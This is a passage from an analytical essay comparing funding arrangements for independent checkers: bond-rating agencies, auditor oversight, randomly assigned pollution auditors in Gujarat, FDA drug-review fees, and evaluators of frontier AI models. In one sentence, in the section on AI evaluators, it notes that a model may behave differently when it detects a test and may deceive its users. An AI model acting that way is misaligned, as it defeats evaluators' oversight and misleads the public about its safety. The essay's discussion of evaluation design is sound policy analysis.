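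Borrowers had a stake in their bond ratings long before they paid for them. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when Moody's first rating of a bond was lower than its market price implied, investors began to demand a higher return. They did so even though the ratings had no legal force and mostly reflected public information.

Moody's began charging borrowers, called issuers, for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. The usual explanation is free-riding. A rating is only a few letters long, so subscribers could easily pass it on to people who had not paid, and photocopiers made it easy to copy a whole manual of ratings.

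Copying does not explain the timing very well. Office photocopiers had been on sale for about a decade by 1970, and investors had always been able to repeat a grade over the telephone. Issuers also became more willing to pay after the railroad company Penn Central went bankrupt in June 1970, owing money on short-term debt that many investors had thought safe. Other borrowers then had to work harder to reassure lenders. Since the 1930s, regulators had barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. That rule helps explain why issuers would pay for a rating, but it was too old to explain why they started in 1970. Most likely, free-riding had long limited what agencies could earn from investors, and Penn Central's failure made issuers a better source of income. With only two agencies and two dates, nobody can measure how much each cause contributed.

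Charging issuers solves the free-riding problem, because an agency that the issuer has already paid can publish the rating for everyone. It can also count as another form of beneficiary pays, since a rating that lowers the interest on a $100 million bond by 0.1 percentage points saves the issuer $100,000 a year. But the issuer benefits from a high rating whether or not it is accurate.

### What happened to the ratings

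For four years, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds during and after those years. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A change in the economy is unlikely to explain this, since it would have affected both agencies' ratings.

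Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, meaning those likely to bring in larger fees and those of lower credit quality. If S&P had simply been correcting ratings that were too strict before 1974, it would have had no reason to concentrate on the customers who paid most. More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Strobl and Xia, cited in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), compared an issuer-paid agency's ratings with an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

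Investors do not always want accurate ratings either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. The likely reason is that regulators make some investors hold more capital against low-rated bonds. An insurer that wants a risky, high-yielding bond can then profit from a generous rating, at least until the borrower defaults. A beneficiary-pays system produces honest information only when the people paying benefit from accuracy, and regulation that attaches consequences to a rating can change whether they do.

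The strongest defence of issuer pays is in the Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020). The think tank concluded that, despite the conflict of interest, issuer-paid ratings gave investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. Part of its evidence is that, among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with lower ratings defaulted more often over ten years. That is a weak test, because ratings can be in the right order and still be far too high. If 10 per cent of top-rated securities default and 40 per cent of the next group do, the order is correct, but an investor who expected 1 per cent of the top group to default will lose a lot of money.

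Adding more agencies does not seem to help. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch grew from a distant third into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies' ratings rose, corresponded less closely to the yields that investors demanded, and became worse at predicting default. Other changes in the bond market may account for part of this, but there is good reason to expect competition to make ratings less reliable. An agency is willing to disappoint a customer mainly because a reputation for honesty will earn it money later. Competition reduces those later earnings and gives the customer somewhere else to go. Licensing many AI evaluators and letting developers choose among them could have the same effect.

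### Mortgage securities and the plan to assign raters

Before the 2008 crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages and sold securities that gave some investors a claim on the repayments ahead of others. Rating agencies gave many of the safest-looking securities their top rating. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* lists "ratings shopping" as a possible cause of inflated ratings. Shopping can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose a bank plans to bundle $1 billion of mortgages, and three agencies estimate that 76, 80 and 84 per cent of the bundle deserves the top rating. If the bank hires the most optimistic agency, it can sell $840 million of top-rated securities. If the middle estimate is correct, $40 million of that does not deserve the rating.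 Choosing an agency at random would sometimes produce an error that large, but over many deals the high and low estimates would cancel out.

At least some people inside one rating agency had a better estimate than the one it sold. In a study cited by Duflo and colleagues, Griffin and Tang examined the agency's ratings of complex debt securities. They found that the staff who monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the more business-oriented staff who rated new deals, and that the size of the disagreement between the two groups predicted later downgrades.

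In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement that required rating agencies to collect payment upfront. This reduced an agency's risk of working for nothing if the bank disliked its opinion, but the bank could still choose a different agency next time. Senator Al Franken's proposal, which the Senate passed in May 2010, would have gone further by having a separate board pick the agency that gave each structured security its first rating. The issuer would still have paid the fee.

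Congress weakened the proposal in the final law. Under the text in the U.S. Code (2010), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was to set up Franken's system after a required study, unless it decided that an alternative "would better serve the public interest". The SEC's December 2012 report on that study considered an assignment system, changes to an existing disclosure programme, and other ways of paying agencies, according to the law firm Orrick. It recommended a roundtable. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that the staff wanted more research before deciding. The SEC held the roundtable in 2013 and adopted other rules for rating agencies in 2014, but left issuers free to choose their rating agencies. In March 2024, S&P, Moody's and Fitch still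 earned 91 per cent of the revenue of the ten agencies registered with the SEC, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The SEC faced a difficulty because a board that assigns work by lottery gives a careless agency as much of it as a careful one. The board could reward accuracy instead, but a bond may take ten years to default and most never do, so it would wait a long time for reliable evidence of which agencies are accurate. Assignment should work better where someone can quickly repeat the check, as with a chimney's emissions or an AI model's answers to a set of test questions.

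### A compulsory fee to oversee company auditors

Listed companies must publish accounts that an outside auditor has examined. After accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board is a non-profit corporation that decides which firms may audit listed companies. It inspects and investigates those firms and can fine them.

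A compulsory fee provides most of the PCAOB's money. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* puts the 2026 fee at $306 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million and firms that trade securities pay the rest. Each listed company's share depends on its market value, so a company with 1 per cent of the listed companies' total market value would pay about $2.8 million. The company owes that sum whatever its auditor or the PCAOB concludes about its accounts, and it cannot send the money to a more lenient overseer instead.

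This pooled fund pays for checking auditors, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The law instead limits the other services that an auditor can sell to a company it audits, because an auditor hoping for a large consulting contract has a further reason to go easy on that company. An auditor now has to weigh the loss of a client against the risk that the PCAOB will inspect its work, which should improve its incentives but does not remove the original conflict of interest.

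A dedicated fee also does not make the PCAOB independent of politics, because the SEC must approve its budget. For 2026 the SEC cut the fee by 18.4 per cent and the budget by 9.4 per cent. It also cut the chair's pay by 52 per cent and the other board members' by 42 per cent, according to CFO Dive. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, likened the fee to a tax on public companies. Thomson Reuters did not consider the budget cut major, and the PCAOB expects to end the year with 817 staff, down from 864. But a government that wanted weaker audits could use the same power to make deeper cuts.

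### The Gujarat experiment

In 1995 farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat went to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, as 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) recounts. In response, the state's High Court required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

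Each plant hired and paid its auditor. The court had included safeguards, such as a limit of three consecutive years with the same audit firm and the threat of decertification for false reports, but plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

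Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that fell under the relevant part of the audit scheme. Most were textile factories. A lottery left 240 plants under the old system and put 233 under a new one with four parts:

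- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, from a central pool of money raised for the study. This covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about 10 days later. The researchers called these repeat measurements back-checks.
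- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score an auditor, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading. They divided the result by the pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its readings vary, to put different pollutants on the same scale. If an auditor reported 120, the back-check found 180 and the standard deviation was 100, the score for that pollutant would be −0.6. Zero meant that the two readings matched. The researchers then averaged the water pollutant scores and the air pollutant scores separately, and took the mean of the two averages.

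Near the end of the second year, Duflo and colleagues also ordered back-checks at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The results were clearest for suspended particulate matter, the small particles in chimney gases. The auditors had reported only 7 per cent of these plants above the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough for the plant to pass without looking suspiciously clean.

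| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, because auditors under the new system still reported far more particulate readings just below the limit than appeared in the back-checks.

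The same audit firms also reported differently depending on who had hired them. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

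### Cleaner factories, where penalties were likely

About six months after the last audits, a survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system increased the average difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had other evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

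The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because of how the regulator penalised plants. It rarely imposed its harshest penalties on those slightly over the limit, so they had little to fear from an honest auditor. But when a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of the time the regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered the electricity company to disconnect it. Better checking reduced pollution only where the regulator was prepared to act on the results, and the same is likely to be true of AI evaluations.

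Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution equipment, and the benefit at about $7,300. The benefit figure depends on uncertain estimates of pollution damage, but a benefit a fifth as large would still roughly cover the cost.

### Which part of the reform mattered

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the lottery can't measure how much each part contributed. Testing the parts separately would have required many more plants.

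The evidence on individual parts is weaker. When the accuracy bonuses began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, after a year of gradual decline. The bonuses are the obvious explanation, though something else could have changed at the same time. Back-checks seem to have mattered too. Auditors who had recently had a surprise back-check at a plant under the old system became more accurate at such plants, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

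Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little. Audit firms working under both systems had the extra income, yet they still reported more leniently for the plants that hired them. An auditor whose work nobody checks can keep the extra money, or share it with the plant, without taking any more measurements.

A simple calculation with invented figures suggests why the parts work better together. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of 10,000 rupees a year from a plant and could keep the plant as a client for two more years. An honest report that loses the client then costs the auditor 20,000 rupees. With a 20 per cent chance of a back-check, the penalty for a false report would have to exceed 100,000 rupees to make honesty more profitable. If a lottery assigns the auditor instead, an honest report loses it no future business, and even a small penalty is enough. The plant could still offer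 a bribe, but the auditor would want compensation for the risk of being caught, so back-checks also make bribery more expensive.

### Whether the reform lasted and spread

The regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012, but the High Court had created the audit scheme and had to agree to any revision. The new system began in 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, describes software that assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can choose who audits which plant. Plants now pay a fixed price for the audit.

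The back-checks fared worse. When Gujarat adopted the reform, J-PAL announced that somebody would double-check auditors' work. But 3ie found that by 2019 officials were still reading the reports themselves, and nobody was returning to the plants to repeat the measurements. Random assignment removes an auditor's reason to please a plant, but without back-checks an auditor can still save money by inventing the readings. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment's comparison since 2015, so it is uncertain how much of the gain in honesty survived.

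Regulators in two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes, but in 2019 they still let companies certify their own compliance. Unlike Gujarat, these states had no court order requiring outside audits and no established auditors to assign.

In August 2025 India's national government issued the Environment Audit Rules, which create a national register of auditors. The auditors will supplement state pollution boards, where 5,671 of 11,562 posts were vacant, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* explains that the rules provide for random assignment, as in Gujarat. But Mongabay India reports that companies can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave payment to later guidelines. If those guidelines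 let companies negotiate fees, India will have copied only part of the arrangement that worked in Gujarat.

The rules also let a government official's report override an auditor's, with written reasons, and do not require anyone to publish the audits. An official under pressure to protect a local employer could therefore set aside a critical report without the neighbours seeing it. The scheme has also been slow to start. At the end of December 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still selecting the agency that would register the auditors. *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, said audits were now mandatory for companies with environmental permits.

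### Supplying the money and choosing the checker

The question of who pays for an audit combines several questions, because one party may pay while another chooses the checker, sets the fee, and decides whether to rehire that checker.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the money | Who chooses the checker | Who can stop using the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond ratings before 1970 | Investors | Each investor | Each investor |
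| Bond ratings since 1974, mostly | The issuer | The issuer | The issuer |
| Franken's proposal for first ratings | The issuer | A separate board | The board |
| American company audits | The company | The company | The company; the PCAOB can also bar an auditor |
| Gujarat before the reform | The plant | The plant | The plant; the regulator could also decertify an auditor |
| Gujarat experiment | A fund raised for the study | A lottery | The researchers and the regulator |
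| Gujarat since 2015 | The plant, at a fixed price | A lottery | The regulator |

The experiment changed both the source of the money and the way auditors were chosen, so it does not prove that the source is harmless. But the auditor's incentives suggest that who chooses the auditor matters much more. If a plant must pay a fixed fee and has no say in who audits it next year, an auditor gains nothing by pleasing it. A government can therefore follow the polluter-pays principle and bill a company for its own inspection without letting it influence the inspector. An AI developer could pay for the evaluation of its models on the same terms, although most evaluators contract directly with the developer.

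Separating payment from the choice of checker is harder when the companies being checked supply most of the checker's income. A drug company that pays a government agency to review its product cannot pick a different reviewer, but the agency may still worry about losing the industry's support when its funding comes up for renewal.

A lottery suited Gujarat because 42 audit firms took part in the first year and any of them could measure smoke. It would suit company accounts less well because an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. AI evaluation is probably similar to accounting, since a new evaluator may need weeks to learn how a developer's systems work. There are also few specialised evaluators, and they have different skills. A public body might therefore have to use judgement instead of a lottery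 to match evaluators to models. Developers would then have a reason to lobby that body, so it would need secure funding and a duty to explain its choices publicly.

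## Drug review paid for by drug companies

American drug companies pay the government agency that decides whether they may sell their products, and they can't choose a different reviewer. But the agency can collect the fees for only five years at a time, and it negotiates the terms of each renewal with the industry.

### Fees in exchange for deadlines

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it as safe and effective. In 1992 the agency took more than 29 months on average to review an application, and regulators abroad were the first to approve 70 per cent of new medicines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). While they waited, companies lost sales and patients went without treatment.

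The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made drug companies pay for more reviewers at the FDA. *FDA User Fee Talks Offer Clues On Upcoming Reforms* (Brossi, Werner and Reynolds, 2026) explains that the fees were to add to the money Congress provided, not replace it, and that in return the FDA accepted performance goals. It would review nine out of ten applications within a deadline of 12 months for a standard drug, or six for a "priority" drug, one that promised a significant improvement on existing treatments. The FDA can meet a deadline by rejecting a drug as well as by approving it. Congress renewed the act in 1997, and the standard deadline began to fall to 10 months.

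No law requires the FDA to meet the deadlines, but Congress has linked renewal of the fees to how well the agency meets them, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If the FDA were persistently late, it could lose the money that pays its reviewers.

### What a company pays

Since October 2026, a company has paid $4,600,753 to submit an application that includes clinical data, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug and device regulation. That is 1.7 per cent less than the year before. Companies also pay a yearly program fee on approved products, which was $442,213 per product in the previous fiscal year, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*.

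The FDA works out how much the programme should raise, then divides the total among the payers. Application fees supply a fifth of it and program fees the rest. To set the application fee, the agency uses the average number of paying applications over the past ten years, according to Lachman Consultants (2026). With a total of about $1.5 billion and about 65 applications, the fee is about $4.6 million. Because the total is set in advance, the FDA gains very little money by approving one more drug. The new product's program fee mostly reduces what the other products pay.

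The fee is small compared with what a successful drug earns. A drug with sales of $1 billion a year takes in $4.6 million in less than two days, so a company that reaches the market a week earlier probably gains more than the fee. In that sense the act follows the beneficiary-pays principle, because companies pay for faster reviews and profit from them. Patients also benefit from faster reviews but don't pay the fee.

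In 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News. By the early 2020s, industry fees covered about two-thirds of the agency's spending on regulating human drugs, a broader category that includes generics. The rule against replacing public money sets a minimum for what Congress provides but doesn't require Congress to match the growth in fees, so it has not kept the public share constant.

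### The value of faster approval

Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that approval times fell from 24.2 to 14.2 months between 1991 and 2002. They attributed about two-thirds of that fall to the fee acts, and much of the effect came in the first five years. On these figures, the Chamber of Commerce overstates the fee programme's effect when it calls the improvement a direct result of the programme.

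Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the value of faster reviews. They put the gain at $7–11 billion for producers and $7–20 billion for consumers. In health terms, they estimated that earlier access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. They called the loss figure an extreme upper bound because they had attributed every withdrawal to the acts and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

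The bound may still be far too low. It relies on reports that patients, doctors and companies chose to send to the FDA, and many harms go unreported. For the painkiller Vioxx, withdrawn in 2004, this method gives 1,349 deaths. David Graham, an FDA drug-safety scientist, and colleagues compared heart attacks among users of Vioxx and users of similar painkillers in a large Californian health plan. Their results imply at least 38,000 deaths nationally. If each death took 16 years of life, as Philipson and colleagues assumed, more than 600,000 life-years were lost to Vioxx alone, about twice the largest estimate of the life-years saved by faster approval.

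Graham's estimate is also uncertain, and another FDA official dismissed the deaths as the product of a mathematical model. No one knows whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. But if the fee acts were responsible for even a quarter of the loss from Vioxx, that would cancel out the lower estimate of their benefit. I would not put much weight on any single figure for the programme's net value, because one widely prescribed drug can change whether the whole programme looks worthwhile.

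### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked whether the deadlines themselves made drugs less safe. Of the 313 drugs they studied, all approved between 1993 and 2004, the FDA had approved 97 in the last two months before a deadline. Severe safety problems later emerged in 14 per cent of those 97, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

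The FDA found mistakes in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 per cent of the rest. The gap is still large, but 15 per cent of 88 is only about 13 drugs, so moving a few from one group to the other would change it noticeably. Janet Woodcock, then the agency's drug chief, told reporters that the "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready", according to CTV News.

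*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) extended the work, first examining when the FDA had approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. After the six-month deadline for priority drugs took effect, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to just over a twelfth of its peak. This pattern was absent before 1992. For standard drugs, approvals bunched in month 12 when the deadline was 12 months, and in month 10 after it changed to 10. It is hard to think of anything other than the deadline that would shift the bunching this way.

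They then followed 337 drugs after approval. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 3.27 times those for other drugs. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. These odds ratios are larger than the corresponding increases in probability. For example, if other drugs had a 5 per cent chance of a new warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 would mean a chance of about 15 per cent for drugs approved just before a deadline.

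Drugs approved just before the deadline might be harder cases, since reviewers can finish easy applications early. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience. They also compared these drugs with ones approved at the same stage of review before the deadlines existed, and found similar results. They took evidence from the FDA's advisory committees to suggest that reviewers under pressure cut short the final discussions about labels and managing risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's 2008 response, so the agency's side of this argument has come partly from people defending its own decisions.

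The evidence that deadlines changed the timing of approvals is strong, while the evidence that they made drugs less safe is weaker but still cause for concern. Neither finding shows that industry money made the FDA lenient, because Congress could have attached the same deadlines to taxpayer funding. European drug regulators also have deadlines, and regulators in several countries rush approvals before holidays and at the end of the year. In practice, though, drug companies were unlikely to agree to pay for reviews that stayed slow.

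### Who negotiates the terms

The more serious charge against the fees is regulatory capture, meaning that an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Every five years the FDA and the companies negotiate a "commitment letter" that sets out what the agency will do with the money. In March 2026, ten agency officials met seven industry representatives, including people from Pfizer, Amgen, Vertex and Bayer, to discuss the draft letter, according to FDA minutes (2026). Another group had met in January to settle the wording on the safety of drugs already on sale, and agreed in principle how much money that work would get, FDA minutes show.

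Patient and consumer groups had separate meetings. In April the FDA gave consumer advocates an overview of the proposed agreement, and the advocates raised concerns about transparency and about independent researchers' access to data. In May the agency held a half-hour meeting to confirm that its talks with the industry had finished. These groups can still lobby Congress, but they would be asking it to reopen a deal that both the regulator and the industry want.

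Defenders of the fees reply that a company must pay whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug, and that the money pays for staff whom Congress had not funded. This is a good answer to the suspicion that companies buy approvals, but a weaker one where the whole industry wants the same thing. The FDA would need the companies' agreement, or a Congress willing to overrule them, to abandon the deadlines or to spend much more of the money on tracking side effects.

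The companies also watch how the agency spends their money. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in February 2026 their negotiators questioned why fee-funded payroll costs had risen in a year when the FDA cut staff. That is a reasonable question from a payer, but it also gives companies a say in how many people regulate them.

Nobody has run a comparison like the one in Gujarat, funding the work of some FDA reviewers with industry money and others with tax money, under the same deadlines, and then checking their decisions. Until somebody finds a way to do that, the case for capture rests mainly on who takes part in the negotiations and what each side stands to lose.

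### The renewal due in 2027

Congress has renewed the act six times, most recently in 2022. The current authority to collect fees expires on 30 September 2027. On 14 August 2026 the FDA published a proposed commitment letter for October 2027 to September 2032. It scheduled a public meeting for 16 September and took written comments until 16 October, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Congress still has to pass the legislation, and it can change the terms (Holland & Knight, 2026).

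Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, describes the deal as the first in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than the one before it and to call for less hiring. Two provisions bear on the safety dispute. The FDA could extend a review deadline once, at its discretion, which might relieve some of the pressure in the final weeks. It would also give companies comments on a drug's label one or two months before the deadline. The Chamber of Commerce likes this because it spares companies late surprises, but it could also protect the stage of review that Carpenter and colleagues thought was being rushed.

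The politics are less settled than the text. Citeline's *Debate On FDA User Fee Reauthorization Begins To Take Shape* reports that Grace Graham, a deputy FDA commissioner, has echoed health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s criticism of user fees and called for reform to ensure public trust, while Democratic congressman Jake Auchincloss has defended them. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025) reported that by November 2025 the administration seemed to have set aside its unease. After Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, a senior FDA official said the result was unlikely to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. Renewal looks likely, mainly because letting the fees lapse would slow the reviews that companies and patients want.

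### What an AI evaluator could copy

The fee itself would be fairly easy to adopt for AI. A government could charge every frontier developer for evaluation, set the total in advance and, as in Gujarat, give developers no say in who does the work. Several existing proposals for AI evaluation fees are roughly like this.

A drug company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so it has strong reasons to hand over its data and pay for a quick decision. American AI developers, by contrast, can generally release a model without a regulator's approval, so a fee would not get them to market any sooner and they would have less reason to accept it. A late drug review keeps the drug off the market, but if an AI evaluator fell behind, the developer could release the model anyway and the public would use it unchecked.

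Drug reviewers also know roughly what evidence to ask for. They and the company can agree before a trial how many patients to enrol and what to measure, and the approved molecule stays the same afterwards. AI evaluators and developers have no comparable agreement on how to test whether a model will deceive its users. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, and its developer may update it a few weeks later. A deadline could therefore do more damage than it has at the FDA, because few people could tell if evaluators had met it by being less thorough.

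An AI evaluator would also have far fewer payers than the FDA, which spreads its fees over dozens of applications a year and a couple of thousand approved products. If five developers shared the cost of an AI evaluator equally, each would supply a fifth of its income, and two or three of them could endanger the arrangement by lobbying against renewal. Congress could reduce that risk by making the fee permanent and letting it rise automatically with the evaluator's workload. But Congress could then no longer threaten to let the money run out, so it would need another way to discipline a slow or wasteful evaluator, such as published reviews of the evaluator's work.

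## Who pays for evaluations of frontier AI

In late 2026, outside evaluators of frontier AI models get their income from donations, contracts with the developers they evaluate, or government salaries. They have no dependable income like the user fees that support the FDA's drug reviewers. However they are funded, they also depend on developers for access, because developers own the models and records that evaluators need to see.

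### Donors, developers and governments

METR, an American non-profit, studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It runs on donations and has accepted no money from AI companies. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Britain's AI Security Institute has also given money, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

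AI companies do, however, give METR "significant free tokens", which it uses for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Tokens are the units of text that companies charge for when someone uses their models, so METR would otherwise have to pay for this computing.

Frontier companies commission other evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that these companies largely decide what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. Paying an evaluator creates a conflict of interest, but an unpaid evaluator still needs an invitation and may face limits on what it can report.

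Government testers are the third group. The British and American institutes have no fee to lose by disappointing a developer, but they have tested models largely with the developers' consent, and their independence is not guaranteed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have constrained the independence and expertise of American federal agencies. The Federation, a science policy non-profit, therefore wants the government to oversee private auditors instead of doing all the testing itself.

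### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

The largest known commitment of money to frontier evaluation comes from a developer, Anthropic. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would embed evaluators at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They will attack models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), assess whether models behave as intended, and test safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work.

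Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), a Reuters story, combines the two amounts in its headline. The $2 billion is the companies' total expected spending, not a fee, and Anthropic's half may cover more than its payments to Accenture. Each company's $1 billion works out to $200 million a year, about twice the combined budgets of the British and American institutes.

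Anthropic will pay its independent evaluator directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding but that neither exists yet. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Anthropic deserves credit for saying so, but its preference for other funding doesn't change the incentives of an evaluator it pays.

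A company can reduce its own control over an evaluator without waiting for a government. Meta did something similar for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions to remove or keep users' posts. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta put an initial $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust. The trust holds the contracts with board members, and nobody can end a member's contract without the consent of separate trustees. Anthropic could put its $1 billion into a similar trust and let the trustees hire evaluators. The evaluators would still worry about what would happen when the money ran out, since the Oversight Board depends on Meta to top up its trust.

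Accenture has other business with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Accenture advertises a cybersecurity product, Cyber.AI, that the two companies launched together. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture's evaluators reported a serious flaw in Claude, they would be criticising a product their colleagues install for clients. After the Enron scandal, Congress restricted what auditors could sell to the companies they audit because of a similar conflict.

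However, Accenture's revenue is roughly $70 billion a year, so even all of Anthropic's $200 million would be about 0.3 per cent of that. A small firm with Anthropic as its only client would have much more to lose from an honest report. Accenture also has other clients who would be angry if it missed a flaw that later hurt them. But it stands to gain more from the relationship than evaluation fees. Its shares rose 7 per cent in extended trading after the announcement, according to Deccan Chronicle, so investors evidently expected the partnership to be good for business.

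### What evaluators ask for

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, want every frontier developer to embed evaluators on five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. Frontier developers should not own or govern them, have other significant commercial business with them, or pay them according to their findings.
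- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and evidence. The developer may redact only to protect a few interests, such as security and intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
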